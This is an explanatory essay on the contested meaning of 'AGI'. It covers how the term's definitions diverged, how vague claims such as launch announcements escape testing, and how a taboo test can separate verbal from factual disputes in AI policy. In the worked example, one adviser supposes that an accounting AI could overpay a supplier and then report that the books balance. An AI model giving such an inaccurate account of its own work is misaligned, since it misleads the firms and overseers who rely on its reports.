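# Replacing vague terms such as AGI with plain phrases and checkable criteria in AI policy debate

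## What "AGI" was coined to mean and how its definitions came apart

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a label for artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. AI companies name it as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and commentators argue over whether it already has, all without an agreed definition. AGI is therefore a contested term, meaning that people in the same debate use it differently and often have a stake in which definition is accepted.

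The word "general" marks a contrast with "narrow" AI, systems that each do one thing. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives reading zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam as examples in a 2026 essay on the term. A program built to read zip codes cannot filter spam. People who spoke of AGI meant a single system that could handle different kinds of problems, as a person can.

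### Origins

The ambition to build AGI is about as old as the electronic computer. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the idea, begins with Alan Turing, who in 1947 imagined machines that could do any job of a "human computer", a person who calculated for a living. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997, although Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates it to the mid-20th century.

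That use appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. The paper's definition covers AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud's examples included organising a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. It did not matter to him whether such a system was conscious, so long as it could replace the people. He also thought AI would probably surpass human capability from the start, because even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would never tire, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

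The term spread by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

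The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to insult the builders of systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also had misgivings about "AGI", conceding that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is outside abstract mathematics.

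Goertzel kept the term because he wanted to gather a community. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he recalled that many researchers had such ambitions but hid them to protect their reputations. He and Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and a regular conference followed from 2008. Goertzel kept the meetings neutral between rival approaches, because earlier talk of "human-level AI" had tended to tie the goal to a particular researcher's preferred method. The meaning of the word was also left open, which was reasonable for a small group of researchers looking for colleagues. Introducing a collection on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as part of the field's subject matter, on which different theories could be expected to differ.

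### The definitions compared

The first book on AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, opened by contrasting AGI with narrow AI, such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving. In a definition that Toner quotes, Pennachin and Goertzel describe AGI as software that solves a variety of problems in different domains and "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings".

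Later definitions dropped the worries and feelings. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, by Dragan, Shah, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a more demanding definition. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", and that he would add physical skill to the requirements.

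François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles and games for testing AI, defined AGI differently in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives his definition as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves novel problems it was not designed for. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, shortens this in *ARC-AGI Series* to "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

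| Definition | How many tasks | Physical tasks | Level against humans | Performing or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Nearly all industrial and military uses of human intelligence | Yes, where a brain directs them | Match or exceed | Mainly performing |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | "A variety" | Not specified | Not specified | Performing, with self-control and feelings |
| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | Exceed | Performing |
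| Dragan and colleagues | Most | No | Match or exceed | Performing |
| Hassabis, in Kantrowitz | All | Yes, as an addition | Match, up to the greatest individuals | Both |
| Chollet, in ARC Prize | Tasks new to the system | Not specified | Match | Learning |

The difference between "most" and "all" matters because it changes which people the system is compared with. A system could match ordinary people at most cognitive tasks without having an original idea. Hassabis also requires the highest human achievements, such as creating a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. Kantrowitz suggested to him that a system with all those abilities would be a superintelligence, a label for AI far more capable than humans in most or all respects. Hassabis disagreed, arguing that Einstein's work lies within the human range because Einstein had a human brain. He reserves "superintelligence"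 for systems that can do what no human brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions. Two people could therefore watch the same machine produce a new theory of gravity and disagree about whether to call it AGI or superintelligence.

A deeper disagreement is whether to count performance or learning, since it concerns what intelligence is. ARC Prize rejects definitions based on economically valuable work, arguing that developers can "buy" skill by giving a system enough training data and built-in knowledge to do well at a task, whatever its capacity to adapt. A model trained separately on every common occupation might satisfy OpenAI's charter and still struggle in an occupation invented the following year. A system that learned as quickly as a bright teenager would meet Chollet's definition even before it could do any job. Hassabis leans towards Chollet's view. He told Kantrowitz that by "general"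 his company means general learning.

Definitions of AGI have varied in whether they include physical work. Science News describes the concept narrowing from machines that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car, to machines that could do what a person does at a computer, and then to machines that could do most of the economically valuable computer work. The charter's wording, read literally, still includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

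Definitions also change in retelling. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) covered the paper that Dragan and colleagues were announcing, and glossed AGI as "better-than-human level AI". A day later SiliconANGLE (2025), writing about the same paper, described systems capable of any intellectual task that a human can perform and then, "put more simply", systems smarter than humans. The term stayed the same, but "at least as capable" had become "better", and "most" had become "any". OpenAI's own definitions also vary. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without the charter's mention of work or autonomy. In Altman (2026), *Our principles*, the company's chief executive restated its mission without defining AGI.

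Writers can refer to a level of AI with a label, a plain phrase or an operational criterion. A label, such as "AGI", names an idea without defining it. A plain phrase says what the speaker means in a few everyday words, such as "AI that can do any office job". An operational criterion states what somebody would observe if the claim were true, who would observe it and under what conditions. Most of the definitions in the table are closer to plain phrases than to criteria. OpenAI's charter, for example, doesn't list the work in question or say who would judge the result. Some researchers have since published definitions that include scores, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no generally accepted empirical test.

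### Jagged capabilities

For a long time these differences looked harmless because people expected AI to advance evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. A machine that met one definition would then have met the rest at about the same time. Toner argues that this expectation failed because AI capabilities turned out to be jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

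Jaggedness matters because it can separate the dates at which a system meets different definitions of AGI. Suppose a system's performance on each of a long list of cognitive tasks is divided by that of the human comparator, so that a ratio of 1 means parity. If every task counts equally, the system is at least as capable as humans at most tasks roughly when the median ratio reaches 1, and at all of them only when the smallest ratio does. These two dates nearly coincide if the ratios rise together, but may be years apart if the ratios are widely spread. The charter's definition weights tasks by economic value, which gives another date. Chollet's definition cannot be assessed from these ratios, because it depends on how much experience the system needed to reach each one.

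The usual example of jaggedness is a model that could answer PhD-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". More recent models are uneven in different ways. AGI Society collected results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These percentages are not on a common scale, and a low score on a hard benchmark can still be better than most people would get, so they are only a rough guide to how the model compares with humans. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, has a human baseline, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96%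 of its levels. But its score depended on the software around the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

People accordingly disagreed about whether Astra was AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither gave a definition, as AGI Society pointed out. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked several people who had thought about the term for years whether AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that it came with the first large language models, which were general even when they were barely articulate. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI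 researcher, denies that today's systems qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Hassabis forecast that AGI was two to three years away, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*.

Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Hassabis are applying different standards, and little of their disagreement depends on what Astra can do. Agüera y Arcas looks for breadth, Bach for learning efficiency, much as Chollet does, and Hassabis for even performance. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, Hassabis said an AGI should behave consistently across all cognitive tasks, which rules out a jagged system by definition.

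### The fuzzy cloud

Toner's essay offers an explanation of how a once-useful word could stop being useful. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points with no single one at its centre. She does not object to fuzziness itself, since love and justice are fuzzy too. A fuzzy word is useful as long as the listener understands roughly what the speaker means.

In the early 2000s every version of AGI was far beyond the systems of the day, so the term gave people roughly the same idea even when their definitions differed. Gubrud's tireless military planner and Goertzel's program with worries of its own are very different machines, but both differed from a spam filter in much the same way. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so listeners now take the word to mean different things. Toner imagines three people who believe they are discussing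 the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included.

She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, because the system was clearly general but also clearly not at human level in most respects. The date is debatable, but her broader point is harder to dispute, since well-informed people now put the arrival of AGI anywhere from several years ago to several years from now.

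Others put more weight on commercial motives. Hassabis complained to Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", after hearing that Sam Altman wished everyone could agree that AGI had already gone by. Sun reports the suspicion that companies dilute their definitions to fit current models, and notes that the wording can have direct financial consequences, as in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Motive cannot be the whole explanation, because definitions already differed over feelings and the human level when hardly anyone stood to gain from the answer. But it may explain some of the later drift Sun describes towards the measurable and the achievable, since jaggedness alone would not push definitions in that direction.

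Toner still finds "superintelligence" usable. The term is no less fuzzy than "AGI", but she thinks it is far enough from present systems to indicate a general direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago. A reader who replied to her essay was less hopeful, and said that misleading definitions of "superintelligence" were already starting to circulate.

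## How a contested term holds up a discussion

People can argue productively about privacy and fairness even when they disagree about what each requires. But a word with several meanings causes trouble when people don't notice that they mean different things by it, or when the choice of word settles a question that the facts leave open. Debates about AI contain at least five versions of this problem.

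### False agreement

People sometimes adopt a common goal without noticing that each of them means something different by it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "illusion of consensus" and defines it as using shared terms that make contested goals look agreed. The paper argues that talk of AGI worsens this and five other "traps" for researchers deciding what to work on.

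Seeing "AGI" often in news stories, research papers and company announcements makes readers feel that everybody knows what it means, so they don't ask. A group can then debate how fast to reach AGI, or who should get there first, without having discussed what it is. This omission matters because definitions reflect different priorities, such as economic value in OpenAI's charter and learning in Chollet's definition.

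Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept the use of contested terms, but they want researchers to treat a dispute over the meaning of AGI as a sign that people's values conflict. They exempt a group at Google DeepMind that favours AGI as a goal but openly calls for study of the disagreements behind it. They also assert that the vast majority of references to AGI fall into the trap, but they support this with examples rather than a count. A writer who leaves AGI undefined has not necessarily misled anyone.

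Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* applies the traps to policymakers, using journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, as an example. The two appeared to settle on the phrase "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs". The article points out that this would include calculators and automated telephone switchboards, which took over work that people once did for a living. The phrase therefore did not pick out the systems Klein and Buchanan were worried about.

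The same article lists rival definitions of AGI, but two of them were meant for other terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was describing "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft was describing "artificial capable intelligence" as any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. "AGI" is so familiar that even a critic of its vagueness used it in place of both terms.

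Coverage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how easy such differences are to miss. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the charter's "most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that the company once defined it as a system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people. A reader of only one article would have had no reason to suspect that the other two definitions existed.

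People may only appear to agree about AGI if they discuss its arrival date or consequences at length and nobody mentions a system that would fall just short of it. Another warning sign is a definition that includes things nobody had in mind, as Klein and Buchanan's included the calculator.

### Announcements that nothing could contradict

At the Astra launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that he left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, and added, "I think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a fuller account from The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual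 concept".

A claim is informative to the extent that some observation would count against it. Brockman's claim was about his own belief, and he invited each listener to apply a private standard. If Astra had gotten every tax return wrong the following week, he would not have had to withdraw the claim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list irrefutability as one consequence of underspecifying a research goal, and press briefings have the same problem.

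Journalists then interpreted what he said at the briefing in two ways, both defensible. Franzen wrote that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that the view was Brockman's own.

Brockman did offer one concrete idea. Forlini reports that he linked the start of the "AGI era" to computer use, meaning a model's ability to operate software as a person would, and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single moment he once predicted. But he did not say how well a system has to use a computer, or why that ability should mark the start of the era.

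Other claims made at the launch were much easier to check. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test on which its previous best model had scored 78.5%. It also said that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level in its safety framework, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Outsiders can dispute either claim by producing contrary results. The second claim also led OpenAI to delay the release to add safety testing and to keep the strongest cyber capabilities from most customers, while Brockman's statement about AGI led to nothing comparable.

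Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a blunter announcement in a post on X on 6 September. In the post, which Duprey (2026) reproduces in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, he wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, that it took four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra, that "AGI has arrived", and that 400,000 more processors are coming. His supporting facts concern the hardware and the pace of progress, and none of them describes what Astra can do.

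Eleven days earlier, Huang had told investors on a call that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* describes another declaration he made before the September post that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. AGI could not have first arrived with both the agents and Astra. The September post gave no test for AGI, so readers could not tell which announcement was right, and outsiders such as the AGI Society had to supply their own criteria.

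Readers can recognise this kind of statement by asking what result would make the speaker take it back. Wording such as "era", "feel" and "for me" often means that no result would.

### Different advice from the same briefing

Vague announcements matter more when somebody has to act on them. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" in which players advise the President during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". In each run, a simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the players worked out what the crisis meant for US security, debated options their staffs had prepared and recommended a course of action.

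The scenario had two turns. In the first, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked the government for direct support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI. The second turn has seemed less far-fetched since the Astra launch.

All the players had the same scenario, but their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, and that judgement depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

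How much time there is to act depends on the definition of AGI, because the term can refer to different points in a process. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely adopted products use it; and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. The gaps between these points can be long or short. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A player who pictures a system that can already disable an enemy's defences will want a decision this week, while one who pictures a system that can do office work very well but isn't yet used in any office can wait for a committee to consider it.

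It is less certain how much of the variation came from definitions. Sarma and colleagues, who date the wargames to 2024, write that recommendations varied "dramatically" with the players' definitions and their beliefs about lead time. The original report says only that recommendations were "contingent" on the time available and therefore on the definition. That report is the better guide because it comes from the people who ran the games, whereas language models drafted most of the later text under the researchers' direction.

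The players also differed in what worried them. Those most worried about falling behind China favoured countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. A player's fear of China may have shaped both their definition and their advice. To isolate the effect of the word, RAND would have had to assign one definition to half the players and another to the rest. RAND had a different purpose, which Girven's introduction to the series describes as preparedness rather than prediction.

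Sarma et al. conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. Even colleagues who share a definition and have much the same training and evidence disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

People can sometimes agree even when a term is contested. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) reports on a meeting of policymakers, including two members of Congress, and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. Participants broadly agreed that more capable, general-purpose and autonomous AI could endanger the economy, national security and global stability, while accepting that "AGI" was contested and the timing uncertain. They could agree because they named the properties that worried them and did not tie the risks to a single milestone.

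When two advisers accept every fact in a briefing about AGI but disagree about its urgency, it helps to ask each of them what event they have in mind and how long the government has before it happens. If they name different events, their shared use of "AGI" has probably obscured part of the disagreement.

### Loaded wording

A phrase can also hold up a discussion because its associations are too strong. On 25 November 2026 Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) under the headline "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. She also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. The summary under the headline referred to a "utopia ruled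 by god in a box".

"Free will" was one of several descriptions in use. Axios' alternative headline uses "human agency" instead, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes the debate as one about whether people should eventually hand over "some decision-making power". These phrases mean very different things. A passenger in a driverless car gives up decisions about steering but keeps her free will. A country that let an AI system write its laws would give up much more, but its citizens would still make their own choices.

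Loaded wording harms a discussion by leaving only one acceptable answer. Hardly any chief executive will say in public that people should surrender their free will, so the accused denies it, and the denial doesn't settle which decisions AI should make. Amodei called the suggestion "absurd" and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks. His denial is also compatible with everything Mills reported about Anthropic's employees, since someone can reject the surrender of free will and still want AI to make many decisions.

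Amodei put the question better when he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. People can argue about that distinction without first accepting or rejecting an insult. But some systems fit both descriptions. A system that decides who receives a welfare payment is completing a task, but to the applicant it is also exercising authority. To make progress, the two sides would have to discuss particular decisions and say who should make each one.

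Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control". Amodei accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, Mills (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. By the next day Suleyman had taken Amodei's side, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios may have chosen its headline to attract readers or because an editor thought it accurate, but either way the executives ended up arguing about one another's slogans.

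One way to check for loaded wording is to ask the question again in more neutral words. Many people who would refuse to "surrender their free will" might well say yes if asked whether an AI system should ever act without a person's approval. If their answer changes that easily, they were responding largely to the original wording.

### Relabelling AI as superintelligence

In 2026 some technology leaders and officials began to say "superintelligence" where they had previously said "AI". This change can alter what a sentence covers. A rule that a person must approve every decision made by "AI" would apply to spam filters. If the rule said "superintelligence" instead, it might apply to nothing that exists yet or, if the speaker uses the word for current models, to every chatbot on the market. Supporters and opponents of strict regulation could both agree to the rule because each side could interpret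 it differently.

In the argument over free will, Castro describes the Axios story as being about "superintelligent systems", while Amodei's denial concerned "AI systems". Someone could consistently want today's unreliable models to decide very little and a proven superintelligence to decide a lot. Someone could also consistently trust a weak system with routine decisions because people can easily overrule it, and refuse to trust a strong one because they can't. A reader who treats the two phrases as interchangeable cannot tell which of these positions anybody holds.

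Relabelling also makes the new word less useful. Toner found "superintelligence" still usable because it referred to something far beyond present systems, but it will lose that meaning if speakers apply it to present systems. The change in vocabulary is easier to observe than any effect it has had on decisions. Some speakers may have adopted "superintelligence" simply because they now expect to build it.

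A reader can detect a relabelling by putting the old word back. If the speaker's evidence fits "AI" just as well, the new label makes the technology sound more powerful but adds no information.

### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), calling "AI" itself a marketing term that lumps different technologies together and arguing that its vagueness serves the people who use it to raise money. On this view, investors cannot easily say that a company has missed an undefined goal, and the company can keep announcing progress towards it. The AI Now Institute similarly complains in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. In Siegler's view, Brockman was using "AGI" as a marketing term, with no apparent downside for himself.

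One reply is that the term became vaguer because the systems improved. Once real models came near Toner's fuzzy cloud of meanings, the definitions were bound to diverge, whether or not anyone profited. Brockman's remark about bits and pieces fits this account. So does Altman's 2024 comment, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even on the year.

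Improvement cannot explain every change, though. Scientific American, citing a researcher named Mitchell, reports that definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. In that case, people lowered the standard because the systems had not improved enough. This supports the critics more than the reply to them, but it does not prove that the motive was commercial. Researchers with nothing to sell might also have narrowed the goal to the part they could make progress on.

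Huang seems to be the critics' best example, but his conduct on the investor call fits their theory badly. His incentive is on record. His company's quarterly revenue had just more than doubled to $96 billion, and his post credited its processors by name. TechSpot understandably presented the post as a sales pitch in its headline. With shareholders listening to the call, he had a strong reason to declare that AGI had arrived, but he said that such milestones hardly mattered and that the important thing was that AI was doing useful and profitable work.

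The evidence about OpenAI is also mixed. Its definition of the "critical" cyber level shows that the company can write a fairly specific standard and accept the burden of meeting it, so it could presumably define AGI more precisely. Any explanation of why it has not done so is an inference.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt goals that have little scientific or social merit. Something similar could happen to definitions. Without anyone planning it, companies and journalists would tend to repeat the definitions that attract money and attention and forget the ones that current systems plainly fail to meet. That would explain why physical tasks disappeared from the definition of AGI, without assuming that Huang was deceptive on some days and candid on others.

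## Testing whether a disagreement is about a word

Two people who disagree about AGI can test whether their disagreement is about the word by avoiding it and seeing how much they still disagree. They don't need to know anyone's motives to do this. The method is called the taboo test, after the party game Taboo, in which a player must get a teammate to say a word such as "baseball" without using that word or obvious hints like "bat" and "pitch".

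The usual illustration is the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says it does and another says it doesn't. If neither can use the word "sound", the first says that the tree sends vibrations through the air, and the second says that nobody hears anything. Each accepts the other's claim, so they disagreed only about what "sound" means.

### The procedure

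The test has four steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms. Anyone who bans "AGI" should also ban "general intelligence", "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "truly intelligent", or one of those will take its place.
2. Have each side restate its claim in the words that remain, preferably by describing what somebody would see happen.
3. Look for a sentence that one side accepts and the other rejects.
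4. If that sentence contains another troublesome word, ban it too and go back to step 2.

If the two sides can't find such a sentence, their dispute is probably verbal, meaning it arises only because they use a word differently. If they find one, they can argue about it instead.

Defining a disputed term helps less than replacing it, though it is the more common advice. People who keep using the word soon return to the meaning they are used to. With AGI, they may also spend a whole meeting arguing about whose definition is right.

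The test can also expose false agreement. Two forecasters might both expect AGI by 2030, but when they restate their forecasts without the word "AGI", one might predict software that handles most office email and the other an end to paid work.

### Chalmers's refinements

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers developed a more careful version, which he calls the method of elimination. He begins with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it along the way. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

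Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. Many disputes are only partly verbal, in that the parties use a word differently and also disagree about the facts.

Chalmers adds a check on the sentence found in step 3, because people who argue about AGI also disagree about other things, such as OpenAI's share price. The new sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable people on both sides would accept the original claim once they agreed that the sentence was true, and reject the claim once they agreed that it was false. He excludes sentences that pass this check only by settling what the word means. For example, two people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet might come to agree by learning who is president of the astronomical society, if they both defer to the president about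 the word "planet", but they would have learned nothing about Pluto.

For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests what he calls the subscript gambit. The parties give each side's definition a numbered label, then state their claims using the labels. AGI-1 could be Dragan and colleagues' version, which covers most cognitive tasks, and AGI-2 could be Hassabis's, which covers all of them. Two people might then find they both think AGI-1 already exists and AGI-2 is some years off.

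One of them may still insist on asking which of the two is really AGI. Chalmers anticipates this reply and answers that the remaining question is about how people use a word. A linguist could settle it with a survey, but nobody would learn anything more about the machines from the answer. For a disputed term X, he recommends asking what role X is supposed to play and then looking for whatever plays it. Someone worried about unemployment can ask which kind of system would put office workers out of a job, and someone worried about security can ask which kind could carry out a cyberattack unaided. These may well be different systems.

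Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did something close to the subscript gambit on a larger scale. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition. Only the one based on performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak and dated, but the split still shows how much the answer depends on the choice of definition.

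### A worked example

Suppose two advisers, Ruth and Omar, are briefing a parliamentary committee. Ruth says, "We already have AGI." Omar says that we don't and won't for years. The chair asks them to restate their claims without using "AGI" or any synonym.

Ruth explains that a single model can write software, draft a lease, prove a theorem and discuss all three in dozens of languages. Omar agrees, having used one to draft a lease the week before. He says he meant that the model had to read more text than a person could get through in a thousand lifetimes, so it doesn't learn as efficiently as a child does. Ruth agrees with that too. The chair asks whether either of them believes anything about breadth or learning that the other denies. They can't think of anything, so that dispute was only about a word.

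Omar is still unhappy with Ruth's written advice, which tells the committee to expect firms to replace their accounts departments within a year. Ruth stands by it, saying the models are reliable enough to work unsupervised. Omar says they are not. They have found a sentence they disagree about, but the chair suspects the dispute is over the word "reliable" and bans that as well.

Ruth now says that a model would make fewer mistakes in a year than the present staff. Omar accepts this but worries about the worst mistake. He thinks that sooner or later the model will pay a supplier ten times over and then report that the books balance. Ruth doubts that this would cost firms more than human fraud and carelessness already do. Banning "reliable" has removed part of the disagreement, and the rest is factual. A group of firms could investigate it by running a model alongside their bookkeepers for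 a year and comparing the largest losses. Ruth and Omar would still have to write an operational criterion specifying how many firms to include and how large a loss would count.

The chair then tries Chalmers's check and asks what each of them would say about AGI if the trial favored the other's view. Ruth would still say that we have it, because she meant breadth, and Omar would still deny it, because he meant learning. Their original dispute was therefore purely verbal, and the trial can't settle it. Their argument over accounts departments was separate, and it is the one the committee needs to hear about.

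### Where the test runs out

Sometimes two people can't restate their disagreement because every word that could express it is banned. In Chalmers's example, a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, argue about whether some act is right. Without "right", "ought" or any other moral word, they can agree on every fact they can still state about the act and still disagree about whether to do it. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he calls the disagreement a bedrock dispute, meaning a real dispute that nobody can state in more basic terms. He thinks disputes over whether mice are conscious can also be bedrock disputes.

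Chalmers warns that people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock, the point where a disagreement can't be restated in more basic terms. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether to call it a car, they are arguing about the word "car". People can likewise describe what an AI system does without the word "AGI". But some definitions of AGI include feelings or consciousness, so an argument that moves from "AGI" to "really understands" may become one about consciousness or feelings.

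Not everyone accepts that there is a bedrock. Daniel Dennett held that once we have settled what a mind can do, any remaining question about consciousness is empty. Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument against critics who see only a web of related words, with no privileged place to stop. People in a policy debate don't have to resolve this. They can stop when banning another word produces only synonyms, then ask whether the committee's decision depends on the question that remains. A rule about cyberattacks probably doesn't depend on whether the attacking system has feelings, though a rule about how to treat the system might.

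### When people are fighting over the word itself

The main objection to the taboo test is that people sometimes have good reason to fight over a word. Chalmers accepts that a dispute about what counts as murder, marriage or torture can change people's lives even when everyone agrees on what happened. Banning the word in such a case removes what they were fighting over.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explained how such a dispute could go on for ever without anyone being confused. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles with no points, judges or end of season. Each team specialises in something different, such as speed, direction, swerve or spin. Its supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, and they try to win over the other supporters, who they know use different standards. Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice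 and "a Christian life" work in roughly this way. He called them essentially contested concepts, whose use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses".

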